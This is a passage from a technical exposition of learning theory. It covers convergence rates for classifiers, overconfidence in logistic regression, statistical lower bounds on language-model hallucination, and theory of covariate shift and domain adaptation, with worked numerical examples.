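Assuming that the inputs have a simple distribution doesn't help. Both theorems still hold when the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and η is infinitely differentiable, because η can still oscillate arbitrarily fast. To get a convergence rate, we need a numerical limit on how complicated the relation between input and label can be. No finite sample can confirm such a limit, so it has to come from knowledge of the problem.

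The theorems don't imply that learning fails on the problems people actually try to solve, where the labels have some pattern. They do mean that when a method works well with a thousand examples, the explanation must include something about the problem as well as the method. They also rule out a best method, since for every method there is a universally consistent one that has a lower error on some distribution at every sample size.

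### Worst-case rates for a fixed family

One way to obtain a rate is to compare the trained classifier with the best member of its family, f_F, instead of with the optimal classifier. If the family has VC dimension d, some method keeps the expected difference R(f_n) − R(f_F) below a constant times √(d/n) for every distribution. Hanneke and Moran (2026) recall in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that this dependence on n is the best possible, and that if the VC dimension is infinite, the worst-case difference doesn't go to zero as n grows.

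An example with d equally likely inputs that the family shatters shows where the square root comes from. Suppose η is slightly above 1/2 at some of these inputs and slightly below at others. Each input receives about n/d labels, so its share of 1s fluctuates by about ½√(d/n). If η differs from 1/2 by less than this, a majority vote is often wrong, and each mistake raises the error rate at that input by twice the difference. Differences of about ½√(d/n) therefore add the most error, because larger ones are easier to detect and smaller ones add less error per mistake. The resulting gap is of order √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as much data.

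The rate improves if the family contains a rule that makes no mistakes. Bousquet and colleagues give the worst-case error in this noiseless case as d/n, up to a constant, so doubling the data halves the error. Ignoring constants, if d = 100 and n = 10,000, then √(d/n) is 0.1 and d/n is 0.01. Neither formula includes the approximation error.

### Rates for a distribution that stays fixed

These bounds are also pessimistic because the worst distribution can change with n. Suppose a region holds a share p of the inputs, and the classifier mislabels the whole region whenever the sample contains nothing from it. If the labels have no noise, the expected error is p(1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially with n for any fixed p. But the worst p for a given n is 1/(n + 1), which makes the error about 0.37/n, so the worst-case error falls only like 1/n.

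In practice, the population usually stays fixed while people collect more data from it. Bousquet and colleagues therefore study "universal" rates, which hold for every distribution but with constants that may depend on the distribution. They consider only the noiseless case, in which the family contains rules with errors as close to zero as desired. For every family with at least three rules, the best possible universal rate is either e^(−n), 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

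For a finite family, the exponential rate follows from a union bound. Let ε be the smallest positive error in the family. A rule with positive error fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so the probability that at least one such rule fits them all is at most the number of rules times (1 − ε)^n. Otherwise, every rule that fits all the examples has zero error.

For infinite families, the rate depends on a guessing game. An opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent then announces the label. The opponent can announce any label, as long as some rule in the family agrees with all the labels so far. A Littlestone tree is a plan for the opponent, in the form of a branching tree of inputs where every finite path of labels matches some rule in the family. If the tree is infinite, the opponent can keep the game going forever and make the learner wrong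 at every step.

One example is the class of rules that predict 1 when x is at or above some threshold. If the threshold can be any real number, the opponent can keep naming a point between the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1, so there is an infinite tree and the rate is 1/n. If the threshold must be a positive whole number, only finitely many thresholds remain possible once some input has the label 1, so there is no infinite tree and the rate is exponential.

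In a VCL tree, named after Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone, the opponent names k inputs at once at step k and can give them any of the 2^k possible labellings. Families with an infinite VCL tree have arbitrarily slow learning rates.

Hanneke and Moran extended this classification of rates to noisy labels, measuring the gap between the trained classifier and the best one in the family. The same trees determine the rate, but finite families now form a separate category.

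| Family | Example | Rate without noise | Rate with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | A list of 1,000 rules | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, with no infinite Littlestone tree | Whole-number thresholds | e^(−n) | Slower than e^(−n), by as little as desired |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, but no infinite VCL tree | Real-number thresholds | 1/n | Faster than n^(−1/2), perhaps only slightly |
| Infinite VCL tree | All rules on the real line | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

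A family of rules with infinite VC dimension has no worst-case rate, but it can still be learned exponentially fast on every distribution. In an example from Bousquet and colleagues, the inputs form separate groups of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each rule may predict 1 only within a single group. The family shatters every group, so its VC dimension is infinite. But the first example with label 1 identifies the group, which leaves only finitely many possible rules.

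The choice of algorithm matters more here than in the worst-case theory, where, without noise, any rule in the family that fits the data achieves nearly the best rate. Bousquet and colleagues describe families for which an exponential rate is possible but some methods that minimise training error are arbitrarily slow. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) finds four possible rates for minimising training error, rather than three.

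An engineer can't use a universal rate to work out how many examples to collect, because the rate's constants depend on the unknown distribution. An exponential rate with a tiny constant in the exponent can stay above 1/n even at sample sizes larger than anyone could practically collect.

### Rates when η changes smoothly

To bound the gap from the optimal classifier itself, we can restrict η. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, use three quantities:

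- The smoothness β limits how fast η can change. For β ≤ 1, η(x) and η(x′) differ by at most a constant times the distance between x and x′ to the power β. For larger β, a polynomial must approximate η near each point with an error of that size.
- The margin α limits how often η is close to 1/2. The probability that η(X) lies within t of 1/2, without being exactly 1/2, is at most a constant times t^α. A larger α means fewer close calls.
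- The input has d coordinates. (This d is not the VC dimension.)

They also assume that the inputs occupy a bounded region of reasonable shape and that their density there stays above some positive constant. Under these assumptions, a suitable plug-in classifier has a gap of at most a constant times

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d))

The exponent comes from two steps. First, the classifier estimates η(x) from examples within a distance h of x. There are about nh^d of these, so the noise in the estimate is about 1/√(nh^d), while the change in η over that distance adds an error of about h^β. The two errors balance when h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), and each is then about e_n = n^(−β/(2β+d)). Second, the classifier disagrees with the best possible one mainly where η is within about e_n of 1/2. Such inputs have probability about e_n^α, and each disagreement raises the chance of error by at most about 2e_n, so the gap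 is of order e_n^(1+α).

With α = β = 1, the gap is of order n^(−2/(2+d)). For two coordinates this is n^(−1/2), so halving the gap takes 4 times as much data. For ten coordinates it is n^(−1/6), so halving the gap takes 64 times as much. For a hundred, it would take 2^51 times as much, or about two million billion times.

Audibert and Tsybakov prove a matching lower bound when αβ ≤ d, so no other method can do better over the whole class of distributions. Methods that succeed with thousands of coordinates, such as image classifiers, must therefore benefit from structure that these assumptions leave out. For instance, the label may depend on only a few combinations of the coordinates.

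The margin assumption makes a large difference. Without it (α = 0), halving the gap when β = 1 and there are ten coordinates takes 4,096 times the data instead of 64. At the other extreme, if η never comes within some fixed distance of 1/2 except where it equals 1/2, the gap falls exponentially with n. These results disproved two conjectures, that no classifier can beat a rate of 1/n and that plug-in classifiers are generally slower than those that minimise training error. But rates faster than 1/n need αβ > d, which only rather special distributions allow. In the paper's example, the inputs are uniform on a ball, and η is 1/2 at the centre and decreases in every direction from there, so the optimal classifier predicts 0 everywhere.

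Learning is slower when the density of the inputs can approach zero, because the classifier has few examples in low-density regions and its estimates there are worse. The best exponent becomes β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d). With α = β = 1, halving the gap then takes about 5.7 times as much data in two dimensions and about 91 times as much in ten.

### Logistic regression with many coefficients

A rate describes how the gap scales but leaves out the constants. For logistic regression, theory can also give the size of the errors. In the textbook result, maximum likelihood recovers the true coefficients with little bias when the model is correct and n is large. It assumes the number of coefficients, p, stays fixed while n grows. Sur and Candès (2019) analysed what happens when p grows in proportion to n.

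With 4,000 examples and 800 coefficients, p/n is 0.2. If the model is correct, the features are Gaussian and the true log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), have a variance of 5 across inputs, then the fitted coefficients centre on about 1.5 times their true values. They are too large because the method fits the noise in the labels, and more data doesn't remove this bias as long as p/n stays the same.

Multiplying every coefficient by 1.5 would not change any predictions, because the score would keep its sign, but it would raise a probability of 0.90 to 0.96. The fitted coefficients also vary randomly around the inflated values, which tilts the boundary between the two predictions and makes the overconfidence worse. The formulas of Sur and Candès imply that when this fitted model gives a probability of 0.90, the true frequency is only about 0.70. The model's error rate is about 0.26 and the optimal classifier's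 is about 0.21, a gap of about 0.06.

Bai and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when the model is correct and has far fewer coefficients (p) than examples (n). The overconfidence is roughly proportional to p/n, so halving p/n should roughly halve it.

### The three-region example with 100 examples

In the three-region example, η is always at least 0.1 away from 1/2, so the gap of a majority vote within each region falls exponentially as n grows. At n = 100 it has hardly begun to fall, because the sample contains no points from region C 37% of the time and a vote among nine labels in region B is wrong 27% of the time.

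Suppose the classifier predicts the most common label overall whenever a region is empty or its vote is tied. Its average gap over all samples of 100 examples is about 0.0075, barely below the 0.008 from always predicting 1, so learning the regions separately gains almost nothing at this sample size. With 1,000 examples, the average gap is about 0.0005.

More data helps in the two regions for different reasons. In region B, the sample already has examples, but their labels are too noisy to show which label is more common. In region C, a few examples would usually be enough, but the sample may not include any. A sample needs 459 examples to have a 99% chance of including at least one from region C, and missing them raises the overall error rate only slightly.

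### Estimating what the sample has missed

A sample can also be used to estimate how much it has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, applies when inputs fall into distinct categories. It estimates the probability that the next input will belong to an unseen category as the share of examples whose category appears exactly once. If 150 of 1,000 emails come from senders who appear only once, the estimated chance that the next email comes from a new sender is about 15%.

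This holds because an example in a sample of n is the only one of its category exactly when it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other n − 1. So the expected share of once-seen examples among n equals the expected unseen probability after n − 1 examples.

The estimate is right on average but can be wrong on any given sample. In the three-region example with n = 100, regions A and B almost always appear many times, so the estimate and the true unseen probability depend only on region C. If C appears exactly once, the estimate is 0.01, although no region remains unseen. If C is absent, the estimate is 0, although the unseen probability is 0.01. The estimate is much more reliable when there are many rare categories, because their errors average out.

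The estimate of the unseen share also depends on the choice of categories. No two photographs are identical, so if each photograph is its own category, every category in the sample appears once and the estimate is 1. An image classifier can still label new photographs because they resemble old ones. The unseen share limits accuracy only when the seen categories carry no information about the unseen ones, as with the coin-toss labels.

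### Language models and facts without a pattern

Some facts, such as birthdays, are close to that extreme. Knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess the next person's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this to derive a lower bound on how often a language model produces false statements. The bound applies to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, where a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text.

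They begin by turning text generation into classification. Imagine a classifier that has to tell valid statements from false ones, where half the test cases are statements from the training distribution and half are false statements picked uniformly at random. A language model can serve as this classifier if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Let |V| be the number of valid ones. Then

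(rate of false statements) ≥ 2 × (classification error) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. They also assume that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. "I don't know" counts as a valid answer. Let s be the number of questions that have a substantive answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With probability at least 99%,

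(rate of false answers) ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays.

Facts seen once matter only because they help estimate how much probability lies on unseen facts. A model may have memorised every birthday it saw once. But if s is 20%, about 20% of the probability in the training distribution belongs to answers that never appeared in the sample. The model cannot identify these answers, so the answers it rates highly account for only about 80% of the training distribution. If the model is calibrated, they also get about 80% of its output. The other 20% goes to answers it rates as unlikely, and only one date in 365 is right for a birthday. The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" to all these questions, but it would then give that response far more probability than the training distribution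 does, and δ would be large.

The bound is weak unless N is large. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0, it is negative at N = 10,000, about 0.08 at N = 1 million and about 0.18 at N = 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose rate of false answers is at most slightly above s, so the bound is close to the best possible when N is large.

In the theorem, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the data, not the share of people whose birthday appears only once. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" also gives an informal version that can be misread on this point. It says that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. If 200 people's birthdays appear once and 800 people's appear ten times each, 20% of the people appear once, but s is only 200/8,200, or about 2.4%.

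Calibration is the assumption most open to dispute. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after the first stage of training, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. They cite measurements in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But their argument concerns the average loss over the whole distribution, while training reduces the loss on a finite sample. A model that memorises its sample could fit it well and still be badly calibrated on the distribution.

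They also reject the claim that such errors are inevitable for language models in general. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes none. (They attribute the survival of these errors in later training largely to benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.)

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid false statements by being miscalibrated. They use Kalai and Vempala's (2024) earlier version of the theory, which has no questions and counts a statement as true if it can occur in the source of the training data. Under the same basic assumptions, the earlier bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough, which left open the possibility that more data would remove the problem. Das and Srivastava close this gap with a condition they call innovation, which holds when the model gives some probability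 to statements outside its training data. In this framework, innovation leads to false statements with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce correct sums it has never seen. The theory therefore bounds errors on arbitrary facts, and the bound applies less to subjects with more pattern.

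Simulations support a link between once-seen facts and errors, and the role of calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The models were then deliberately miscalibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This halved the rate of false statements in some cases, with the largest reductions where many facts appeared only once.

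## What theory proves about distribution shift

The guarantees so far apply to new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Under covariate shift, η(x) and the best prediction at each input stay the same, but a classifier with a tiny gap on the source can have a large gap on the target. Its mistakes may lie in regions that have little source data but are common in the target. The model may also be misspecified, so that the best-fit parameter depends on which inputs are common. More source data removes mistakes in sparse regions, but it doesn't change the parameter a misspecified model converges to.

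### Mistakes where source data are sparse

The density ratio w(x) is how many times more frequent the input x is in the target than in the source. An average over the target equals an average over the source with each input weighted by w(x). Applying this to the formula for the gap gives

R_T(f) − R_T\* = E_S[ w(X) |2η(X) − 1| · 1{f(X) ≠ f\*(X)} ] ≤ W (R_S(f) − R_S\*)

where the subscripts S and T stand for source and target, and W is the largest density ratio. Under covariate shift, the gap therefore grows at most W-fold.

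In the three-region example, suppose region C grows from 1% to 50% of the inputs, while the other two regions shrink roughly in proportion.

| Region | Source share | Target share | Density ratio | Added risk on the source if the prediction is reversed | Added risk on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 0.5 | 0.810 | 0.405 |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.56 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| C | 1% | 50% | 50 | 0.008 | 0.400 |

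The rule that always predicts 1 is suboptimal only in region C, so its gap grows by the full factor of 50, from 0.008 to 0.40, although η has not changed. Its error rate rises from 9% to about 49%, while the Bayes error rises only from 8.2% to about 9.3%. A test on 1,000 source examples would not have revealed the original gap, because it was smaller than the standard error of the measured error rate.

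The bound is exact here because all the mistakes lie where the density ratio is largest. For a classifier that reverses only the prediction in region B, the gap falls from 0.018 to 0.010, although the bound allows it to reach 0.90. To tell which case applies, an engineer has to know where the mistakes are as well as how many there are.

More source data shrinks the gap on the target toward zero if the classifier can learn each region separately. With a majority vote in each region, the average gap is about 0.18 after 100 source examples and about 0.002 after 1,000. In general, a method that is Bayes-consistent on the source is also Bayes-consistent on the target if every set of inputs with positive probability in the target also has positive probability in the source.

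To guarantee the same gap after a shift with density ratio W = 50, the gap on the source has to be 50 times smaller. That takes 50 times as much data if the gap falls like 1/n, and 2,500 times as much if it falls like 1/√n.

W is often enormous or infinite. If an input has 100 independent coordinates and each contributes a ratio of up to 1.1, the largest ratio is 1.1^100, or about 14,000. If the inputs follow a normal distribution and only its mean moves, the ratio has no upper limit. The mean squared density ratio, E_S[w(X)²], can still be finite, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

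R_T(f) − R_T\* ≤ √( E_S[w(X)²] × (R_S(f) − R_S\*) )

When the mean of a normal distribution moves by one standard deviation, the mean squared ratio is e, or about 2.7, so if the gap on the source is 0.01, the gap on the target is at most about 0.16. In the three-region example, the mean squared ratio is about 25. The bound for always predicting 1 is 0.45, and the true gap is 0.40.

Neither bound applies when the target contains inputs that the source never produces. Even infinite labelled data from the source cannot determine the right answers for those inputs. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) make this point in *Learning When to Stop*, which is about imitating an expert's decisions, and they let the learner abstain for this reason.

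### A best fit that moves with the inputs

Suppose y = x², and we fit a straight line by least squares. If the inputs are uniform on an interval from a to b, the best line has slope a + b, so the slope is 1 on the interval from 0 to 1 and 3 on the interval from 1 to 2. More data from the first interval only brings the fitted slope closer to 1.

A model that is nearly right on the source can be badly wrong on the target. The person fitting the line would see nothing alarming in the source data, because the line explains about 94% of the variance in y between 0 and 1. At x = 2, however, it predicts 1.83 when the true value is 4, and its mean squared error between 1 and 2 is about 240 times that of the best line for that interval.

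Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, give a formula for how a small change in the inputs moves a regression coefficient. Making inputs near x more common changes the coefficient in proportion to the model's misfit at x, meaning the true average of y there minus the fitted value. It also matters how much leverage x has, which for a slope is its distance from the average input. In the example, the line is too low at both ends of the interval, so extra inputs near 1 make it steeper and extra inputs near 0 make it flatter. If 1% of the inputs move to x = 1, the slope rises by about 0.01. If the model is correctly specified, the misfit is zero everywhere and the coefficient doesn't move. (They use the formula to measure, from a single sample, how sensitive a result is to a shift.)

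Suppose we want a confidence interval for the mean of a normal variable with variance 1, and the target distribution may be up to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of δ from the source. To allow for that shift, the interval extends on either side of the sample mean by the usual term, which shrinks like 1/√n, plus √(2δ), which doesn't depend on n. With δ = 0.02, the margin is at least 0.2 for any sample size.

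### Weighting the source data

If the density ratio w(x) is known and finite, importance weighting can train a model for the target by multiplying the loss on each source example by w(x) and minimising the total. The average weighted loss over the source equals the average unweighted loss over the target, so with unlimited data the method finds the best fit for the target. For example, suppose a line is fitted to y = x², with source inputs uniform between 0 and 2 and target inputs uniform between 1 and 2. The weights are 0 below 1 and 2 above it, and they change the fitted slope from 2 to 3, which is correct for the target. If the source inputs stopped at 1, weighting could not help because no source examples would fall in the target's range.

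*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proved that these weights are asymptotically optimal when the model is misspecified, and that equal weights are optimal when it is correct. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between the two, because weighting makes the estimate noisier.

To see how much noisier, suppose that every example contributes noise of the same variance σ². The variance of a weighted average of n examples is then σ²E_S[w²]/n, compared with σ²/m for a plain average of m target examples. Setting them equal gives the effective sample size:

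m = n / E_S[w(X)²]

In the three-region example,

E_S[w²] = 0.90 × 0.5² + 0.09 × 0.56² + 0.01 × 50² ≈ 25.3

so 100 source examples are worth about 4 from the target. Nearly all of the 25.3 comes from region C, where a single example has as much weight as a hundred from region A.

The loss in effective sample size from weighting rises steeply with the size of the shift. When the mean of a normal distribution moves by one standard deviation, the effective sample size falls by a factor of about 2.7. The factor is about 55 for two standard deviations and about 8,100 for three.

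People often estimate the effective sample size from the weights in the sample, by dividing the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. This estimate can be far too high. If a sample of size 100 contains one example from region C, the estimate is about 4, as it should be. But 37% of samples of that size contain none, and their weights are so similar that the estimate is almost 100. The average weight reveals the problem in this case, since it is about 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

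One compromise is to raise each density ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the fit more stable but less well matched to the target. With a power of one half, the weights in the three regions are about 0.71, 0.75 and 7.1, and the 100 examples have an effective sample size of about 60. But region C receives only about 9% of the total weight, although it makes up half of the target.

Weighting also has no effect on some methods. All the examples in a region have the same weight, so a majority vote within each region gives the same answer with or without weights. Weighting changes the fit only when the model can't fit all the inputs at once. Even then, it leads only to the best fit within the family. If a model gives every input the same probability, the best fit is 0.91 on the source and about 0.51 on the target, so after weighting it still predicts 1 everywhere and its gap is still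 0.40.

Weighting can lower the loss on the target and still increase the error rate. In the earlier one-parameter logistic model, x = 1 always has label 1 and x = 100 always has label −1. Suppose 0.5% of the source inputs and 10% of the target inputs are at 100. The unweighted fit has a positive θ, so it is wrong on the 10% of target inputs at 100. The weighted fit converges to the negative θ that minimises logistic loss on the target, which is wrong on the other 90%. Shimodaira's optimality result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns Kullback–Leibler loss and not the error rate.

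### When weighting is unnecessary

If the model is correctly specified, the true parameter gives the lowest expected log loss at every input, and therefore on every distribution of inputs (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*). This is why ordinary maximum likelihood on the source can converge to the best parameter for the target.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a result for finite samples. Above a certain sample size, the excess log loss on the target is, with high probability, at most of order

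Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

up to a logarithmic factor. Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target, which measure how sharply the expected log loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. The inverse of I_S describes how uncertain the parameters are after training on the source, and I_T describes how much such errors cost on the target. The trace, Tr, adds up these costs over all directions in the parameter space. Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor for every parameter in a neighbourhood, even if it uses weights.

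The theorem holds even if the density ratio is unbounded. In the paper's linear regression example, the source inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and the target has mean α and variance σ² in each coordinate. The trace is then |α|² + σ²d. With ten coordinates, σ = 1 and a mean shift of length 3, the trace rises from 10 to 19, so the shift roughly doubles the excess loss. But by the formula for the effective sample size, weighting to correct for the same shift would divide the sample by about 8,100.

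In the logistic regression example, the shift is perpendicular to the true coefficients, so it doesn't change the distribution of η(X). It still makes the bound worse by an amount proportional to the square of the shift's length. This happens because the fitted coefficients are never exactly right, and a long shift multiplies their small error in that direction.

The plug-in inequality and a standard bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence also imply that the gap is at most √(2 × excess log loss), so an excess log loss of 0.005 guarantees a gap of at most 0.1.

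Ge and colleagues suggest that their assumption fits modern practice because large models are expressive enough to be approximately correct. This is the weakest step in applying the theorem, which assumes a unique minimum and an invertible Fisher information matrix. Large neural networks usually have neither, since many settings of their weights produce the same predictions. The theorem can also require a very large sample. In the logistic example, the required size grows like d⁴(1 + r⁶), where r is the length of the shift. For d = 10 and r = 3, that is 7.3 million even before constants, although Ge and colleagues say this requirement may not be tight. Flexibility alone also isn't enough. They cite Ma and colleagues (2023), who studied a broad class of nonparametric regression problems in which unweighted training is provably suboptimal under covariate shift even though the family contains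 the true function.

When the model is misspecified, unweighted maximum likelihood can fail to converge to the best fit for the target in cases where the weighted version does. The bound for the weighted version contains the squared density ratios and requires a finite W. When the model is correct, this bound is never better than the one without weights. The proof that weighting is optimal under misspecification covers only a setting constructed for that purpose.

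### The transfer exponent

The density ratio compares the two distributions at every input, including inputs where the classifier is never wrong. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2019), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, compare the excess risks directly. When the same rule in the family is best on both distributions, a number ρ is a transfer exponent if some constant C satisfies

(excess risk on the target)^ρ ≤ C × (excess risk on the source)

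for every rule in the family, where the excess is measured from that best rule. If the excess risk on the source is e, the excess risk on the target is then at most (Ce)^(1/ρ).

Both bounds at the start of this section are special cases when the best rule is also the optimal classifier f\*. If the largest density ratio W is finite, then ρ = 1 and C = W. If the mean squared ratio E_S[w²] is finite, then ρ = 2 and C = E_S[w²].

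For example, a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 might predict 1 at or above a threshold t and 0 below it. If every label is 1, the best threshold is 0, and the classifier is wrong on all inputs below t. Its target error is t if the target distribution is uniform. If the source has density 2x, inputs near 0 are rare and the source error is only t². The ratio of target density to source density is infinite at 0, but the transfer exponent is 2. A source error of 0.0001 therefore means a target error of 0.01. If the source error falls like 1/n with n source examples, halving the target error takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. With a transfer exponent of ρ, it takes 2^ρ times as much.

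The exponent can change when the source and target are swapped. If training uses the uniform distribution and the target has density 2x, an error of 0.01 on the source becomes 0.0001 on the target, so the shift helps. The exponent also depends on the family of rules. If every rule in the family ignores the colour of an image and only colour changes, the excess risk stays the same, even when none of the target's colours appeared in the source.

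Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) had earlier defined an exponent for problems with a smooth η. It compares how much probability the source and the target place on small balls around target inputs. Both exponents help explain why some shifts are harmless and others slow learning down. But Hanneke and Kpotufe's exponent depends on the best rule, which the learner doesn't know.

### A bound without covariate shift

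All these results assume that η is the same in both distributions, or at least that the best rule is. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the target error without this assumption. For a family F of VC dimension d, and m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, every rule f in F satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ½D + 4√((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) + λ

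The four terms are as follows.

- R_S(f) is the error rate on the source, which labelled source data can estimate.
- D is the divergence between the two samples of inputs. For any two rules in F, we can compare how often they disagree in the source sample and in the target sample. D is twice the largest such difference.
- The square root allows for the fact that D comes from finite samples.
- λ is the sum of the source error and the target error of the single rule in F for which this sum is lowest.

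To prove the bound, let h be the rule that defines λ. The target error of f is at most the target error of h plus the frequency with which f and h disagree on the target. That frequency exceeds their frequency of disagreement on the source by at most half the population divergence. Their disagreement on the source is, in turn, at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives every term in the bound except the square root, which accounts for estimating the divergence from samples.

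A simpler version of the bound, also in the paper, uses a divergence measured over all possible sets of inputs. No finite sample can estimate this divergence accurately for arbitrary distributions. D is easier to estimate because it considers only sets on which two rules in F disagree. Ben-David and colleagues show how to compute such a divergence by labelling source inputs 0 and target inputs 1 and training a classifier to tell them apart. The lower the classifier's error, the larger the divergence. In practice they train it with a surrogate loss, so the result is an approximation.

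λ is the only term that cannot be estimated without target labels, because it includes an error rate on the target. In the earlier example where the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight, the divergence is zero, yet a rule with no errors on the source is wrong on every target input. The source and target error rates of every rule add up to 1, so λ = 1 and the bound is useless, since no error rate can exceed 1 anyway.

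The bound can also be too loose to compare classifiers. In the three-region example with all eight possible rules, half the divergence is 0.49 and λ is about 0.17. Without the square-root term, the bound is about 0.75 for both the rule that always predicts 1 and the optimal rule, although their true error rates on the target are 0.49 and 0.09, respectively. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the square-root term adds 0.32, and both bounds exceed 1. The density-ratio bound on the gap separates the two rules, since it is zero when the source gap is zero, but it relies on η staying the same.

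Ben-David and colleagues analyse the case where a few target labels are available and training minimises α times the target error plus (1 − α) times the source error. This weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½D + λ), with D now measured on the full distributions. A larger α reduces the effect of the shift but relies more on the small target sample. In their experiments on sentiment classification, intermediate values of α did better than using only source data, only target data, or equal weights for all examples.

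### What no method can do without target labels

Without target labels, no method can guarantee success in general unless the divergence and λ are both small, even under covariate shift. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee a low target error. Let the source be uniform on the even numbers up to some large K and the target uniform on the odd numbers, and let F consist of threshold rules. Two threshold rules disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, which contains almost the same share of the even numbers as of the odd ones, so the divergence is close to zero. Suppose every even number has label 1. The training data would be identical whether the odd numbers all had label 1 or all had label 0, so any method has a target error of at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. Covariate shift holds in both,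 because no input occurs in both distributions and η can take any value on the odd numbers. When the odd numbers have label 0, λ is close to 1.

A small λ isn't enough either. Suppose all source inputs lie below 1 and have label 1, while all target inputs lie above 1 and share one unknown label, either 0 or 1. Suppose also that F contains a rule that always predicts label 1 and a rule that predicts label 1 for inputs below 1 and label 0 for inputs above 1. Both rules are perfect on the source, and one of them is also perfect on the target, so λ = 0. But it is impossible to tell which one from source data and unlabelled target data, however much of each is available.

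Ben-David, Lu and colleagues also found pairs of problems that look identical in the training data, where importance weighting makes the classifier much better for one problem and much worse for the other. So anyone deciding whether to use weights has to rely on beliefs about the target labels that they can't confirm from the data.

These failures do not require an extreme shift. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, showed that the total sample size needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related and with a small family of classifiers that contains a perfect rule for the target.

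Suppose there are K possible inputs, half with label 1 and half with label 0, in no recognisable pattern. The source is uniform on all K inputs. The target is uniform on one of the two halves, so the density ratio never exceeds 2, and either "always 1" or "always 0" is perfect on the target. The learner only has to find out which half the target is, but the data contain no information about this unless some input appears in both the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample. With n source and m target examples, the expected number of matches is nm/K. If K is a trillion, the two samples need about a million examples each before a match becomes likely.

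This is consistent with the density-ratio bound, which guarantees a small gap on the target only when the gap on the source is small. Here the source labels have no pattern, so the source gap stays close to 1/2 unless n is comparable to K. Twice that is about 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the target.

Ben-David and Urner also have a positive result. In some settings, most of the large sample can consist of unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect, and the learner then needs only about as many labelled source examples as the VC dimension normally requires. In the example with K inputs, if the target sample covers most of its half of the inputs, a handful of labelled source examples is enough.

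### Learning from several environments

When η changes, something else about the problem has to stay the same. Data from several environments, such as hospitals or time periods, can suggest what it is.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard toy example. One feature causes the label y, which equals that feature plus noise. The label in turn causes a second feature, which equals y plus noise of variance 1. The causal feature and the noise in y both have variance E², and E varies between environments. A regression on both features gives the second one a coefficient of E²/(1 + E²), which is 0.5 when E = 1 and 0.9 when E = 3. A regression on the causal feature alone always gives a coefficient of 1. Methods based on invariance therefore keep only features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment.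 They lose accuracy where the discarded features would have helped, and they fail if the relation between the label and its causes also changes.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow that relation to change. They require only that η in each environment is a fixed function of the input x and a quantity that can be estimated without labels. They learn the function from labelled data in the training environments and estimate the quantity from unlabelled data in the target.

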